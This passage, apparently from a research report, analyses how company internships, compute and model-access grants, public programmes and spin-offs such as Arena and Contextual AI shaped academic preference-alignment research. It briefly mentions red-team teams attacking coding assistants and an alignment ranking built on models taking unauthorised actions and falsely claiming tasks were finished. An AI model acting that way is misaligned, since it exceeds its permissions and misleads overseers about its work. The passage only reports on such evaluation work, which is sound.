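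Meta's project with New York University (NYU) needed much larger models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could act as its own reward model. They argued that human judgements could hold back systems that might eventually surpass people, and that a reward model kept fixed during training cannot improve.

They started with Meta's Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round of training then had four steps:

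1. A separate, fixed version of Llama 2 writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model on all the pairs.

The team did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94 percent to 15.38 percent after the first round and 20.44 percent after the second. The model also became better at grading. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the team expected the gains to level off eventually.

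Later papers addressed the weakness in mathematics and examined why the method works. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model grade individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analysed a simplified version of the method in which an answer's reward is the log probability the model assigns to it.

Meta's contribution probably mattered more here than Alibaba's or Microsoft's in the other two projects. Llama 2 was free to download, but repeatedly training a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more hardware than the RRHF experiments needed. Three of the seven authors, Weizhe Yuan, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and Jason Weston, list both Meta and NYU. Someone with a double affiliation can be an intern, a part-time student or an employee with a university post, and the title page does not show which.

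### How much research is joint

Bosten and Kleinberg measured company involvement in 58,687 papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2000 and 2024. They sorted affiliations by searching for company names and words such as "University". They found at least one company author on 27.65 percent of the papers and only company authors on 2.68 percent, so about 25 percent were joint work. That figure slightly overstates collaboration with universities, because the study groups research institutes and non-profits with them.

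The share of papers with a company author stayed below 25 percent from 2002 to 2018, then climbed to a peak of 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Researchers had written nearly all of the 2022 papers before ChatGPT came out. If ChatGPT had set off a surge in joint work, the share should have been highest in 2023 and 2024.

Older counts show that the rise began earlier. Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 language-processing papers and found that the share with an author at a large technology company grew from 5 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2022. Their 2022 figure is much lower than 36 percent because they searched only for the 100 largest listed technology companies, which excluded private ones such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Who should I Collaborate with* (Abuwala, Zhang and Wang, 2023) found that the share of collaborative papers rose between 2012 and 2020,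 although it also counted papers from national laboratories and think tanks as collaborations.

Company involvement also varies by venue. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, 35 percent of papers at EMNLP, one of the largest conferences, had a company author, compared with 18 percent at workshops. The overall share could therefore change if some venues accept more or fewer papers, even if people work the same way as before.

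In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to classify the affiliations on AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, as academic, industrial or mixed. The classification failed for about a third of the papers, usually because the affiliations were missing or garbled. To correct for this, they checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand and assumed that the rest of that year's unclassified papers had the same mix. The table shows joint papers as a share of each year's total, calculated from their counts.

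| Year | All papers | Unclassified | Joint, before correction | Joint, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 32% | 20% | 27% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 30% | 22% | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 29% | 19% | 25% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 37% | 17% | 28% |

Collaboration appears to decline after 2022 in the uncorrected figures but is roughly flat in the corrected ones. The correction for 2025 is based on a check of only 50 papers, of which 30 percent were joint. The researchers therefore added 30 percent of the 16,462 unclassified papers to the 7,441 known joint ones and got 12,380. With a sample of 50, the true proportion could easily lie between 17 and 43 percent, which would put the joint share for 2025 anywhere from 23 to 32 percent, a range that covers every other year in the table.

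The number of joint papers tripled between 2022 and 2025, from 3,985 to 12,380, and so did the number by academics alone, from 9,553 to 28,541. Company names appeared on many more papers in 2025 than in 2022, mostly because there were many more papers overall.

Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the joint share with the share expected if authors teamed up at random. If four in five authors were academics, for example, chance alone would make 67 percent of five-author papers joint. Even after the correction, the real share was typically a third to a half of the expected share. This comparison exaggerates the divide between universities and companies, because people mostly write with colleagues and students at their own institution. The lack of any sustained upward trend is more informative. Computational linguistics, the category closest to post-training, had no clear trend either.

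None of these studies counts papers on preference alignment separately. A flat share of papers written jointly by companies and universities is evidence against a general surge in collaboration after ChatGPT, but those papers could still have shifted from translation or question answering to RLHF.

### What affiliation counts miss

An intern may not list the company as an affiliation. Xu listed only Johns Hopkins on the CPO paper, and an automatic count links the paper to Microsoft because two Microsoft employees were also authors. If they had helped without being named as authors, the only trace of the link would have been a footnote, which such a count does not cover.

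Affiliation counts miss more of a company's influence after an internship ends. Suppose a student spends a summer at a company learning to train reward models, publishes one paper with her supervisor there, and then writes three more on the subject at her university. An affiliation count would link only one of her four papers to the company, even if she would have written none of them without the internship. If the company had kept the summer's results private, the count would show no link at all. She might also teach the subject to younger students who have never worked for a company.

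The affiliation on a student's latest paper is a poor guide to whether she has worked for a company. In the ACL 2022 sample, about 30 percent of authors had a company affiliation, whereas 74 percent of the students with available information had interned or won a company scholarship at some point. The two percentages cover different groups, and many of the internships probably had nothing to do with the student's later topic.

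Counts of joint papers can also overstate companies' influence. A professor may bring a finished idea to a company because she needs its computers, and the resulting paper looks the same as one in which the company chose the problem. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest by definition, but stress that having a conflict does not mean the author acted on it.

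### Who chooses the problem

Companies probably choose the problems interns work on, because a supervisor has to justify the project to an employer and an intern with only a few months benefits from a problem the team has already prepared. Companies also tend to publish on subjects close to their products. Abdalla and colleagues found that Salesforce concentrated on dialogue systems and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, worked heavily on translation.

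*Self-Rewarding Language Models* fits this account fairly well. Its repeated rounds of DPO follow a procedure from a 2023 paper whose first author, Jing Xu, is also one of this paper's Meta co-authors. The earlier version used a fixed, external reward model, which the new paper replaced with the model's own judgements. The NYU authors may have proposed that change, but Meta researchers were already developing the procedure.

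CPO is better evidence that students choose hosts who share their interests. Haoran Xu published on machine translation in 2021 with Benjamin Van Durme and Kenton Murray, who are also among his Johns Hopkins co-authors on CPO. The two Microsoft co-authors, Amr Sharaf and Young Jin Kim, helped evaluate GPT models as translators in early 2023. Xu, Sharaf and Kim then worked together on ALMA, the model that CPO improved. Xu's interest in translation cannot have come from Microsoft, because he had it at least two years earlier.

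The timing of RRHF also weakens the case for company control. DPO, from a group that listed no company affiliation, followed a month later and also objected that PPO was complicated and took a lot of compute. University researchers could evidently find this problem in the published literature without a company pointing it out.

But students do not always choose a host by subject. Abdalla and colleagues noticed that many of the strongest partnerships were between neighbours, such as Microsoft and the University of Washington, or Salesforce's regional headquarters in Singapore and Nanyang Technological University. A student who picks a company because it is nearby is less likely to find a team that matches her interests, and has more reason to accept whatever project the company offers.

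Students may usually compromise by keeping their field and adopting a method that the company finds useful. Xu's work fits this pattern, though he may equally have come across DPO on his own. He was a translation researcher before and after he began working on preferences, and the CPO paper's stated goal is to advance machine translation and language models. A count of papers on DPO and its variants would still include it as preference alignment.

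## Compute credits, model access and company grants

A student who returns to university after an internship usually loses access to the company's machines, and her department may have little to replace them with. Companies offer some help through calls for proposals. The winners stay at their universities and receive compute credits, access to the company's models, hardware or cash. These awards could reach professors who would never take a company job and students who could not get an internship. But they could have drawn these people to preference alignment only if they needed the help and the calls favoured that subject.

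### How scarce compute is at universities

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing for their time. University laboratories built about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

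The study also compared the hardware that teams reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences. Teams with a company author used hardware five times more powerful than other teams, and about 30 percent of these company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. But some company teams had no better equipment than a typical university group.

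These figures predate ChatGPT. Later signs of a shortage come mostly from the companies that offer to relieve it. Amazon said that tight budgets had forced many universities to slow their AI research, but it was announcing free time on its AI chips and had an obvious interest in saying so. The number of applicants is better evidence. According to Microsoft Research's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*, 170 universities in 33 countries sent close to 400 proposals to one call for credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The chip maker NVIDIA says on its undated *Academic Grant Program* page that it gets too many proposals to give individual feedback and is not accepting new ones for now.

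A shortage of compute can change what academics study even when no company offers a grant. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 branches of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in such words in a branch was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.76 percent. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with academics leaving subjects they can no longer afford.

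Many university researchers turned to models that companies had already trained. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that a company can draw outside research towards its interests by releasing a model. Meta may have done this with LLaMA, which Stanford's Alpaca team used soon after its release without having to write a grant proposal on a set theme. Post-training suits groups that can't train their own base model, because it starts from a finished one.

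### What a preference experiment costs

A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Alpaca, illustrates how much hardware preference research needs. In a common set-up, each parameter being trained takes up 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A frozen parameter, which training doesn't change, takes only 2 bytes.

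| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The language model | A copy of its starting point | 7 × 16 + 7 × 2 = 126 GB |
| RLHF with PPO, four models of equal size | The language model and the model that estimates how well an answer will score | A copy of the starting point and the reward model | 2 × 7 × 16 + 2 × 7 × 2 = 252 GB |

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor, has 80 GB of memory, so DPO needs at least two and RLHF at least four. In practice both need more, because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each calculation.

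Researchers can save memory in DPO by computing the frozen model's probabilities once, before training, and then removing that model from memory, which leaves 112 GB. They can also freeze the whole model and train a small set of added parameters, as the Johns Hopkins and Microsoft team did for machine translation. The team's 13-billion-parameter model would take 26 GB when frozen, and its 12 million added parameters only about 0.2 GB, so the job would fit easily on one H100.

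The cost of a training run is the number of processors times the hours times the hourly price per processor. The Alpaca team used eight processors for three hours and paid less than $100, which puts the price below $4.17 per processor-hour in March 2023. Alibaba's RRHF experiments took four to six hours on eight processors, so each run would have cost between $133 and $200 at $4.17 per processor-hour. A paper usually needs many runs, because researchers have to compare methods and fix mistakes, and a hundred runs would have cost $13,000 to $20,000.

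Awards differ greatly relative to these costs. Microsoft's programme offered up to $20,000 in Azure credits, according to Boston University's *Call for Proposals*. The full amount would pay for the hundred runs. In March 2026 NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* for research on training offered up to 30,000 H100 hours, enough for more than 600 runs even if the H100 were no faster than the older chips that Alibaba used. At the Alpaca price, that many hours would cost up to $125,000.

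NVIDIA also lets a winner use at most eight processors at once and cancels unused hours after six months, and these limits matter more than the total. Eight H100s running day and night would take 156 days to use 30,000 hours, so the largest award is equivalent to one eight-processor machine for most of half a year. Its 640 GB of memory, calculated as in the table and not counting activations, is enough for DPO on a model of up to 35 billion parameters or RLHF on one of up to 17 billion. DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, the size Meta used in its self-rewarding experiments with NYU, would need 1,260 GB.

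A grant of this kind lets a group run many more small experiments but does not give it a company's resources. Groups could often have paid for small experiments without a grant, since a modest travel budget would have covered renting the hardware for one RRHF run. Grants therefore probably mattered more to the poorest groups, and to projects that used commercial models heavily, than to preference research in general.

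### How a grant can steer a topic

NVIDIA's March 2026 call for proposals shows how a company can influence research topics. The company lists the subjects it wants, including new post-training methods, and asks applicants to link their proposals to at least one. Language model projects must use NVIDIA's own models, such as Nemotron, wherever possible, and other projects must make extensive use of its software. Winners should acknowledge the company's support and report their publications, code and talks to it. NVIDIA warns that failing to report will influence future awards. Its reasons for rejecting proposals include a poor fit with the topic and a lack of experience with its technology.

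Suppose a professor studies how models fail on unusual inputs and needs processors. She could switch to post-training, or she could keep her subject, fine-tune Nemotron on unusual inputs and describe the project as a post-training method, which the call for proposals is broad enough to allow. Both choices would produce a winning proposal with "post-training" in the title, but the grant would have changed what she studied only in the first case.

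The type of award affects how much control the donor has afterwards.

Cloud credits pay for time on the donor's machines and often leave the choice of model open. Microsoft's winners could use OpenAI's GPT-4 or openly released models such as Llama 2. Credits for a special chip are more restrictive. Amazon's Build on Trainium programme gives access to Trainium, the company's own AI chip. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks for proposals that use popular open-source software and contribute to it. Data Phoenix's *Amazon's Build on Trainium will allocate up to $110M in credits* reports individual grants of up to $500,000, and up to $11 million for partner universities. Both winning projects in UC Merced's *Amazon Funds Research into Making AI More Efficient* (2026) work with the chip and aim to make AI more efficient. A researcher studying human preferences has little reason to choose Trainium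 over other hardware.

Model-access credits pay for answers from the donor's models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, which researchers can spend on any of its publicly available models within a year. The Alpaca team generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500, so at that price the full award would pay for more than 100,000. It would not pay for processors to train Llama. Recipients must follow OpenAI's usage policies. In its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI tells researchers whose accounts it has banned over their research to submit an appeal, which makes these credits a risky basis for a study of misuse. OpenAI does not extend awards, so researchers who need more must apply again and can describe their progress.

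Donated hardware gives the donor less control over later research topics, because the researcher can keep using the machine after the project ends. A second NVIDIA *Call for Proposals* from March 2026, covering inference and AI agents, offers up to two DGX Spark desktop computers. Each has 128 GB of memory, just enough for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model before counting activations. With activations included, the training would fit on one machine only with one of the shortcuts described above.

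Cash is the most flexible form of support because it can pay a student's salary. Amazon's research awards for 2026 are worth $50,000 to $80,000, and according to University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, the company describes them as unrestricted gifts. For applicants from universities that mainly serve minority students, Microsoft (2024) added $50,000 in unrestricted funding to its $20,000 of credits. A company that gives unrestricted money can still influence research topics through its choice of winners, but it has no grounds to object if the winners change their plans.

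### What the calls asked for

OpenAI's three programmes differ in size by several orders of magnitude. The small credits are open to researchers at any time, and alignment is the first of several suggested subjects. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), the company committed $50 million in grants, compute and model access to a group of 15 institutions. The table compares these programmes with those of three other companies.

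| Programme | Date | Size | Topics | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Reopened February 2025, with reviews every three months | Up to $1,000 in credits each | Alignment, fairness, interpretability, misuse, robustness and others | Researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | Closed February 2024 | $10 million in all; $100,000 to $2 million each, or $150,000 for a student | Control of superhuman systems | Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals, including newcomers |
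| OpenAI, NextGenAI | March 2025 | $50 million in all | Use of AI in research and education | 15 institutions |
| Microsoft Research, Accelerate Foundation Models Research | Launched April 2023, since ended | Up to $20,000 in credits each in the 2023 call | Alignment with human goals and preferences, useful applications, science | University faculty |
| NVIDIA, Academic Grant Program | Calls of March 2026 | Up to 30,000 H100 hours each | Training, post-training, new model designs, inference, agents and others | Faculty at universities that train PhD students |
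| Amazon Nova AI Challenge | First year from November 2024, second from December 2025 | $250,000 per team, plus credits and prizes | Safe AI for writing software | Ten student teams a year |

OpenAI describes its largest programme, NextGenAI, as a way to speed up research and transform education with AI. The programme is not about alignment, and its scope would include a biologist who uses ChatGPT. If its funding were split evenly, each institution would receive about $3.3 million, more than the biggest Fast Grant. Counting all of OpenAI's university funding as support for post-training research would therefore greatly exaggerate that support.

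Microsoft's programme looks like a much better candidate, because the first goal in its call was to align AI systems with human goals and preferences. The winners' projects are more varied than that goal suggests. Microsoft Research lists a Carnegie Mellon project under it that combined several language models using human feedback and reinforcement learning. Furong Huang of the University of Maryland won an award for models that make sequences of decisions. Two of the 19 related papers on her entry mention RLHF or human feedback in their titles, and others are about image watermarks and robot control. The same list includes projects on describing radar signals in words, generating three-dimensional scenes for self-driving cars and simulating molecules.

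The list covers only the winners, so it does not show whether Microsoft broadened its definition of alignment or applicants stretched their proposals to fit it. Either way, researchers could win an award under the heading of human preferences without studying them.

NVIDIA uses the word "alignment" even more broadly. In 2025 the company had a grant category called "Alignment and Inference", for which Technion's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* lists a prize of one DGX Spark. Sorbonne University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* describes the category as covering explainability, reliability, running models efficiently and looking up documents while answering. By March 2026 NVIDIA listed post-training as a theme of its call on training, and put "model alignment techniques" under safety in its call on inference, next to protection against attackers. It wanted post-training research to improve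 performance on particular tasks, languages or subjects such as chip design and mathematics, so a DPO paper could qualify, but so could many projects unrelated to human judgement.

Amazon's challenge also began closer to alignment than it is now. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), an overview by the company's artificial general intelligence group, describes a tournament in which five university teams built safe coding assistants and five others attacked them, partly to test "safety alignment methods". The second year is about agents that help to build web applications, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. The ten teams include the previous winners from Illinois and Purdue and newcomers from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins, according to University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. The sponsorship comes to $2.5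 million a year, and the students use Amazon's service for building custom models. The students may well use preference training to make an assistant refuse dangerous requests, but Amazon rewards them for a secure assistant, however they build it.

The clearest request for post-training skills comes from Microsoft's fellowships for 2026. Microsoft Research lists projects led by its own staff and seeks academics to join them. Fellows in the United States receive $47,000. One project aims to post-train the models that find documents for search, advertising and chatbots. Another aims to make post-training by reinforcement learning far more efficient and to develop techniques for Microsoft Research's own models. Doctoral students at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois won these two places. Only two of the year's 17 listed projects mention post-training in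 their titles.

Here the company chose the problem before it chose the student, which is the most direct influence a grant can have. But for the search project, the company asks for people who already have a strong background in reinforcement learning or document retrieval, and says that experience developing post-training algorithms would be extremely valuable. A student with that experience was working on post-training before the fellowship, so the fellowship cannot explain why she started, though it may keep her in the field and move her from chatbots to search.

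Julian Togelius of NYU welcomed Amazon's Trainium money. But in NYU's *Amazon Puts $110M Into Academic Generative AI Research*, he urged colleagues to work on subjects that large technology companies are not investing in, for instance because they are too narrow or experimental to sell to shareholders. If many academics follow his advice, commercial demand for post-training could drive some of them away from post-training research.

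### Did the grants come before the papers?

Nathan Lambert noticed in October 2023 that the number of new RLHF papers had risen a lot since August. According to Microsoft Research's *How to apply*, Microsoft opened its call for applications on 24 August and notified the winners on 22 September, so papers that came out in August and September cannot have resulted from those awards. Alibaba's RRHF and Stanford's DPO had appeared earlier, in April and May.

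A few academics had Microsoft's support before then. Microsoft's *AI for all* dates the start of the programme to April 2023, and the company ran a small pilot before the open call. The four pilot projects that Microsoft chose as examples covered teaching English, summarising radiology reports, monitoring traffic and searching the astronomy literature. Evelyne Viegas, who directs Microsoft's work with universities, said that ChatGPT had excited her as a language researcher and then made her worry that academics would lack access to such models. In this case ChatGPT led to the grants, but it could also have led academics to the same subject without them.

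OpenAI's Fast Grants came later still. Northwestern University's *OpenAI* gives the deadline as 18 February 2024, nine months after DPO was published. With grants of $100,000 to $2 million, the $10 million could pay for at most 100 projects and perhaps for very few. Their subject was different, too. OpenAI wrote that RLHF might no longer be enough for systems that people cannot fully understand, such as a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. It was most interested in three other lines of work:

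- weak-to-strong generalisation, which asks how a capable model behaves after learning from a less capable supervisor
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems.

Weak-to-strong generalisation overlaps with post-training, since researchers usually test it by fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker one's answers. A specialist in reward models could have applied without changing their research much. But OpenAI was mainly paying people to go beyond the method that had made ChatGPT a success. It also said that applicants needed no alignment experience and that it was especially keen to bring new people into the field. This was the most open attempt among the programmes in the table to change what researchers worked on. If it succeeded, it expanded alignment research outside preference alignment.

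Later grants could still have sustained the growth in preference papers after other causes had started it. A student who won $150,000 in 2024, half for living costs and half for compute and research, might have stayed in the field a year longer than she otherwise would have. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the Fast Grant winners, so readers can't tell from it how many later wrote about preferences.

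### Philanthropy and commercial demand

OpenAI launched the Fast Grants "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how much each side paid. A reader commenting on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Schmidt supplied at least half of the money. The commenter names Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations, but gives no source. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says only that a portion came from Schmidt. The commenter's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

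The split matters because a philanthropist who funds alignment research is not trying to buy post-training skills for a product. Schmidt has also funded this research without OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit he founded with Wendy Schmidt, had given more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects by the time it joined the UK's Alignment Project.

Philanthropists were paying for academic alignment research before ChatGPT existed. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $16.6 million in grants in April 2022. This was more than the total for the Fast Grants, which closed 22 months later. The recipients included researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Toronto and Northeastern, and many of the recipients worked on interpretability. Professors could still have found money to study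 alignment without ChatGPT, though not necessarily to study RLHF.

Companies also pool their money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Microsoft. The Forum supports an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists university projects that include a Morgan State University study of cybersecurity work with and without AI, tests at Illinois of AI agents' hacking abilities, and research at Toronto on how groups of models punish bad behaviour. The subjects matter to companies that must show their products are safe, but they are only distantly related to training on preferences.

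### Public programmes

Governments offer an alternative to company grants, although companies supply some of the resources. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives American researchers computing, models and teaching materials, with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy. According to Washington University, the pilot reviews proposals monthly and makes awards for 12 months, and Microsoft has committed $20 million in Azure credits to it. A researcher who thanks NAIRR for her compute may therefore have used a company's machines.

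NSF also funds preference research directly. It awarded $599,969 to the University of Massachusetts Amherst for a project on what people's preferences mean and on the strong assumptions that RLHF makes about them. In its award record, *RI* (for "Robust Intelligence"), NSF justifies the work on the grounds that RLHF is at the core of many of the most successful approaches to alignment. The sum is about 30 times Microsoft's usual maximum and 600 times OpenAI's research credits. The record mentions no role for firms in the award, but their success with RLHF helped make the case for it, an indirect influence that a count of company grants would miss.

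Britain's main effort is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. When the institute announced the project's first 60 grants, it put the total at £27 million. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic backed the project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute can add cloud computing time.

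OpenAI gave £5.6 million in February 2026, or about a fifth of the total, according to gend.co's *OpenAI Funds Research*. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project* reports that the institute oversees the selection of projects and that OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice. If so, OpenAI's contribution increases the number of projects funded but does not determine their subjects. The resulting papers may still thank a programme that OpenAI helps fund, but a reader who took this as a sign of commercial influence would be attributing to the company choices made by civil servants and their advisers.

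## Companies founded out of university labs

A professor who founds a company based on her group's work owns part of it, and her students may become its first employees. A company grant, by contrast, funds her research without making her part of the firm.

Spin-offs connect commercial demand and academic research in both directions. A lab builds a method, a dataset or a public service, investors decide that firms would pay for it, and some of the group leave to run a company. The company can then fund research, employ students and share data, and its success can convince other academics that the topic has commercial value. If the university work came first, investors were backing a topic the group had already chosen, and the company could only have influenced later papers.

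### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Wei-Lin Chiang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked on computer systems before ChatGPT, including using reinforcement learning to optimise databases. According to Quinn's *In The Arena*, ChatGPT appeared in the third year of Chiang's doctorate and led him to look for research relevant to it. He and some fellow students spent about four months building the Vicuna chatbot. They wanted better evidence than GPT-4's verdicts that Vicuna beat Stanford's rival model, so they built a website where people could judge the models themselves.

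The site, Chatbot Arena, opened in May 2023 under LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the names. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, but it gives each model a single score instead of scoring each answer. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, the higher-rated one should win about 62 percent of their decisive votes.

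Each vote for one answer over the other is a human comparison of the kind used to train models with RLHF and DPO. The students had set out to measure chatbots, but the votes also gave them a growing supply of preference data.

The site collected 30,000 votes in its first month. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had more than 240,000 by March 2024. Nine of the paper's 11 authors were at Berkeley, one was at Stanford and one was at the University of California, San Diego. Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of the Berkeley authors, had joined after the first version. His doctoral research used statistics to make machine learning more reliable. He told Quinn that the team expected to produce a paper, not a company.

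Many of the students went back to their own research after the paper came out, but Chiang dropped his and worked only on the site. Around the same time, OpenAI asked to test an unreleased model there, and traffic rose about tenfold when the model came out. Chiang took this as a sign that the big developers cared about the ranking. His account comes from a profile published by Felicis, one of the company's investors, and founders may remember their motives as purer than they were. But the developers' interest began roughly a year after the project did, so it cannot explain why he chose the project.

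In April 2025 Angelopoulos, Chiang and Ion Stoica turned the project into a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Stoica, a Berkeley professor, had supervised Chiang's doctorate and had already co-founded several companies, including Databricks and Anyscale. Before it became a company, the site relied on volunteers, university support and sponsorship. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Google's Kaggle among its early backers. Angelopoulos told Quinn that without a company they could not have hired the people or raised the money they needed, and the site would probably have closed.

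The company then raised money quickly. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* covers the first two rounds in the table, and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* covers the third.

| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seed round, led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office | $100 million |
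| December 2025 | Annualised sales, three months after the first paid product | Over $30 million |
| January 2026 | Series A, led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office, at a valuation of $1.7 billion | $150 million |
| June 2026 | Annualised sales | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Series B, led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, at a valuation of $3.1 billion | $200 million |

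The three rounds add up to $450 million. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations that use its evaluations to improve their models. According to Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, one way they do this is to put several unreleased versions of a model on the site under anonymous labels and release the one people like most. Arena therefore sells a service that developers use directly in post-training.

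In October 2026 Arena also had a preliminary alignment ranking of models, based on problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These problems are closer to the rest of alignment research than users' votes for the answer they prefer.

### What Arena gave back to universities

Most of the 11 authors did not become founders, and outside researchers can still use the votes. For example, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses them to study whether people's standards have risen. The data suit that question because voters don't know which model they are judging, and many of the models stayed exactly the same during months of voting. Researchers can download such data without a job, grant or co-author from the company, so counting affiliations would not reveal the company's influence.

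Arena also funds academics. Arena's *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* offers tenure-track faculty in the United States up to $50,000 per project and sometimes access to its datasets. The suggested topics are ranking methods, the validity of measurements, learning from human preferences, and safety and alignment. Arena chose seven fellows for spring 2026. Lihua Lei of Stanford is studying whether the Bradley–Terry formula is good enough for RLHF when people's preferences differ. Emmanuel Candès, also of Stanford, is developing ways to rank models from fewer comparisons.

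Arena says it wants to support research without directing it, and the projects run independently by default. As with NVIDIA's calls for proposals, a list of topics can still influence what people propose. But the seven grants total at most $350,000, about 0.2 percent of what Arena raised in January 2026. They also came three years after Chatbot Arena opened, too late to have caused the growth in preference papers in 2023 and 2024. Arena has since opened a second call for autumn 2026 on the same terms.

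Jobs may matter more than grants. Zhang says Arena's staff came from places including Berkeley, Stanford, Google and DeepMind. A student who joins Arena has moved into industry, which probably affects her publications much as joining any other company would.

### Contextual AI and learning from single labels

Contextual AI, which builds language model systems for businesses, is less clearly a university spin-off. Its co-founder and chief executive, Douwe Kiela, held a post at Stanford, but he had developed the company's founding idea at Facebook. The idea was to have a model look up documents before it answers. The company started in 2023 and was one of the employers that offered Nathan Lambert a job that autumn. Its best-known contribution to preference alignment came afterwards.

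Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed KTO, a way to train on single answers that someone has marked good or bad. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky list Stanford as their affiliation, Winnie Xu and Niklas Muennighoff list Contextual AI, and Kiela lists both. Ethayarajh was an intern at Contextual AI, so the paper is also an example of research done through internships.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and that the difference between a small gain and a slightly larger one matters less the further they are from that point. KTO applies this to answers. Like DPO, it starts from the change in an answer's probability since training began:

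r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It then compares r with a reference point, z₀, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. With the default weights, the loss is:

- good answer: 1 − σ(β(r − z₀))
- bad answer: 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))

As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method reacts. If β is 0.1, z₀ is 2 and r is 12, the loss is 0.27 for an answer labelled "good" and 0.73 for one labelled "bad". Training therefore lowers the probability of an answer that has become much more likely but that somebody disliked.

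If the model made a good answer more likely by drifting far from its starting point, the reference point, z₀, would rise too, so this shortcut would barely lower the loss. Calculating z₀ exactly would take too long, so the team pairs each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch and averages the change in probability. If the average is negative, they use zero.

KTO's commercial appeal is that, unlike DPO, it can learn from a single thumbs-up. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, a post on the company's website, Ethayarajh pointed out that firms already have records of customer conversations, which they can label by whether a sale followed. Paying experts to compare answers, by contrast, is slow and expensive. In his slides, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, he calls access to preference data the biggest bottleneck to alignment in production.

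For the experiments, however, the team mostly took public sets of comparisons and split each pair into one good and one bad example. It did not use sales records. A lost sale is a much noisier label than a rejected answer, since the customer may have found the product too expensive.

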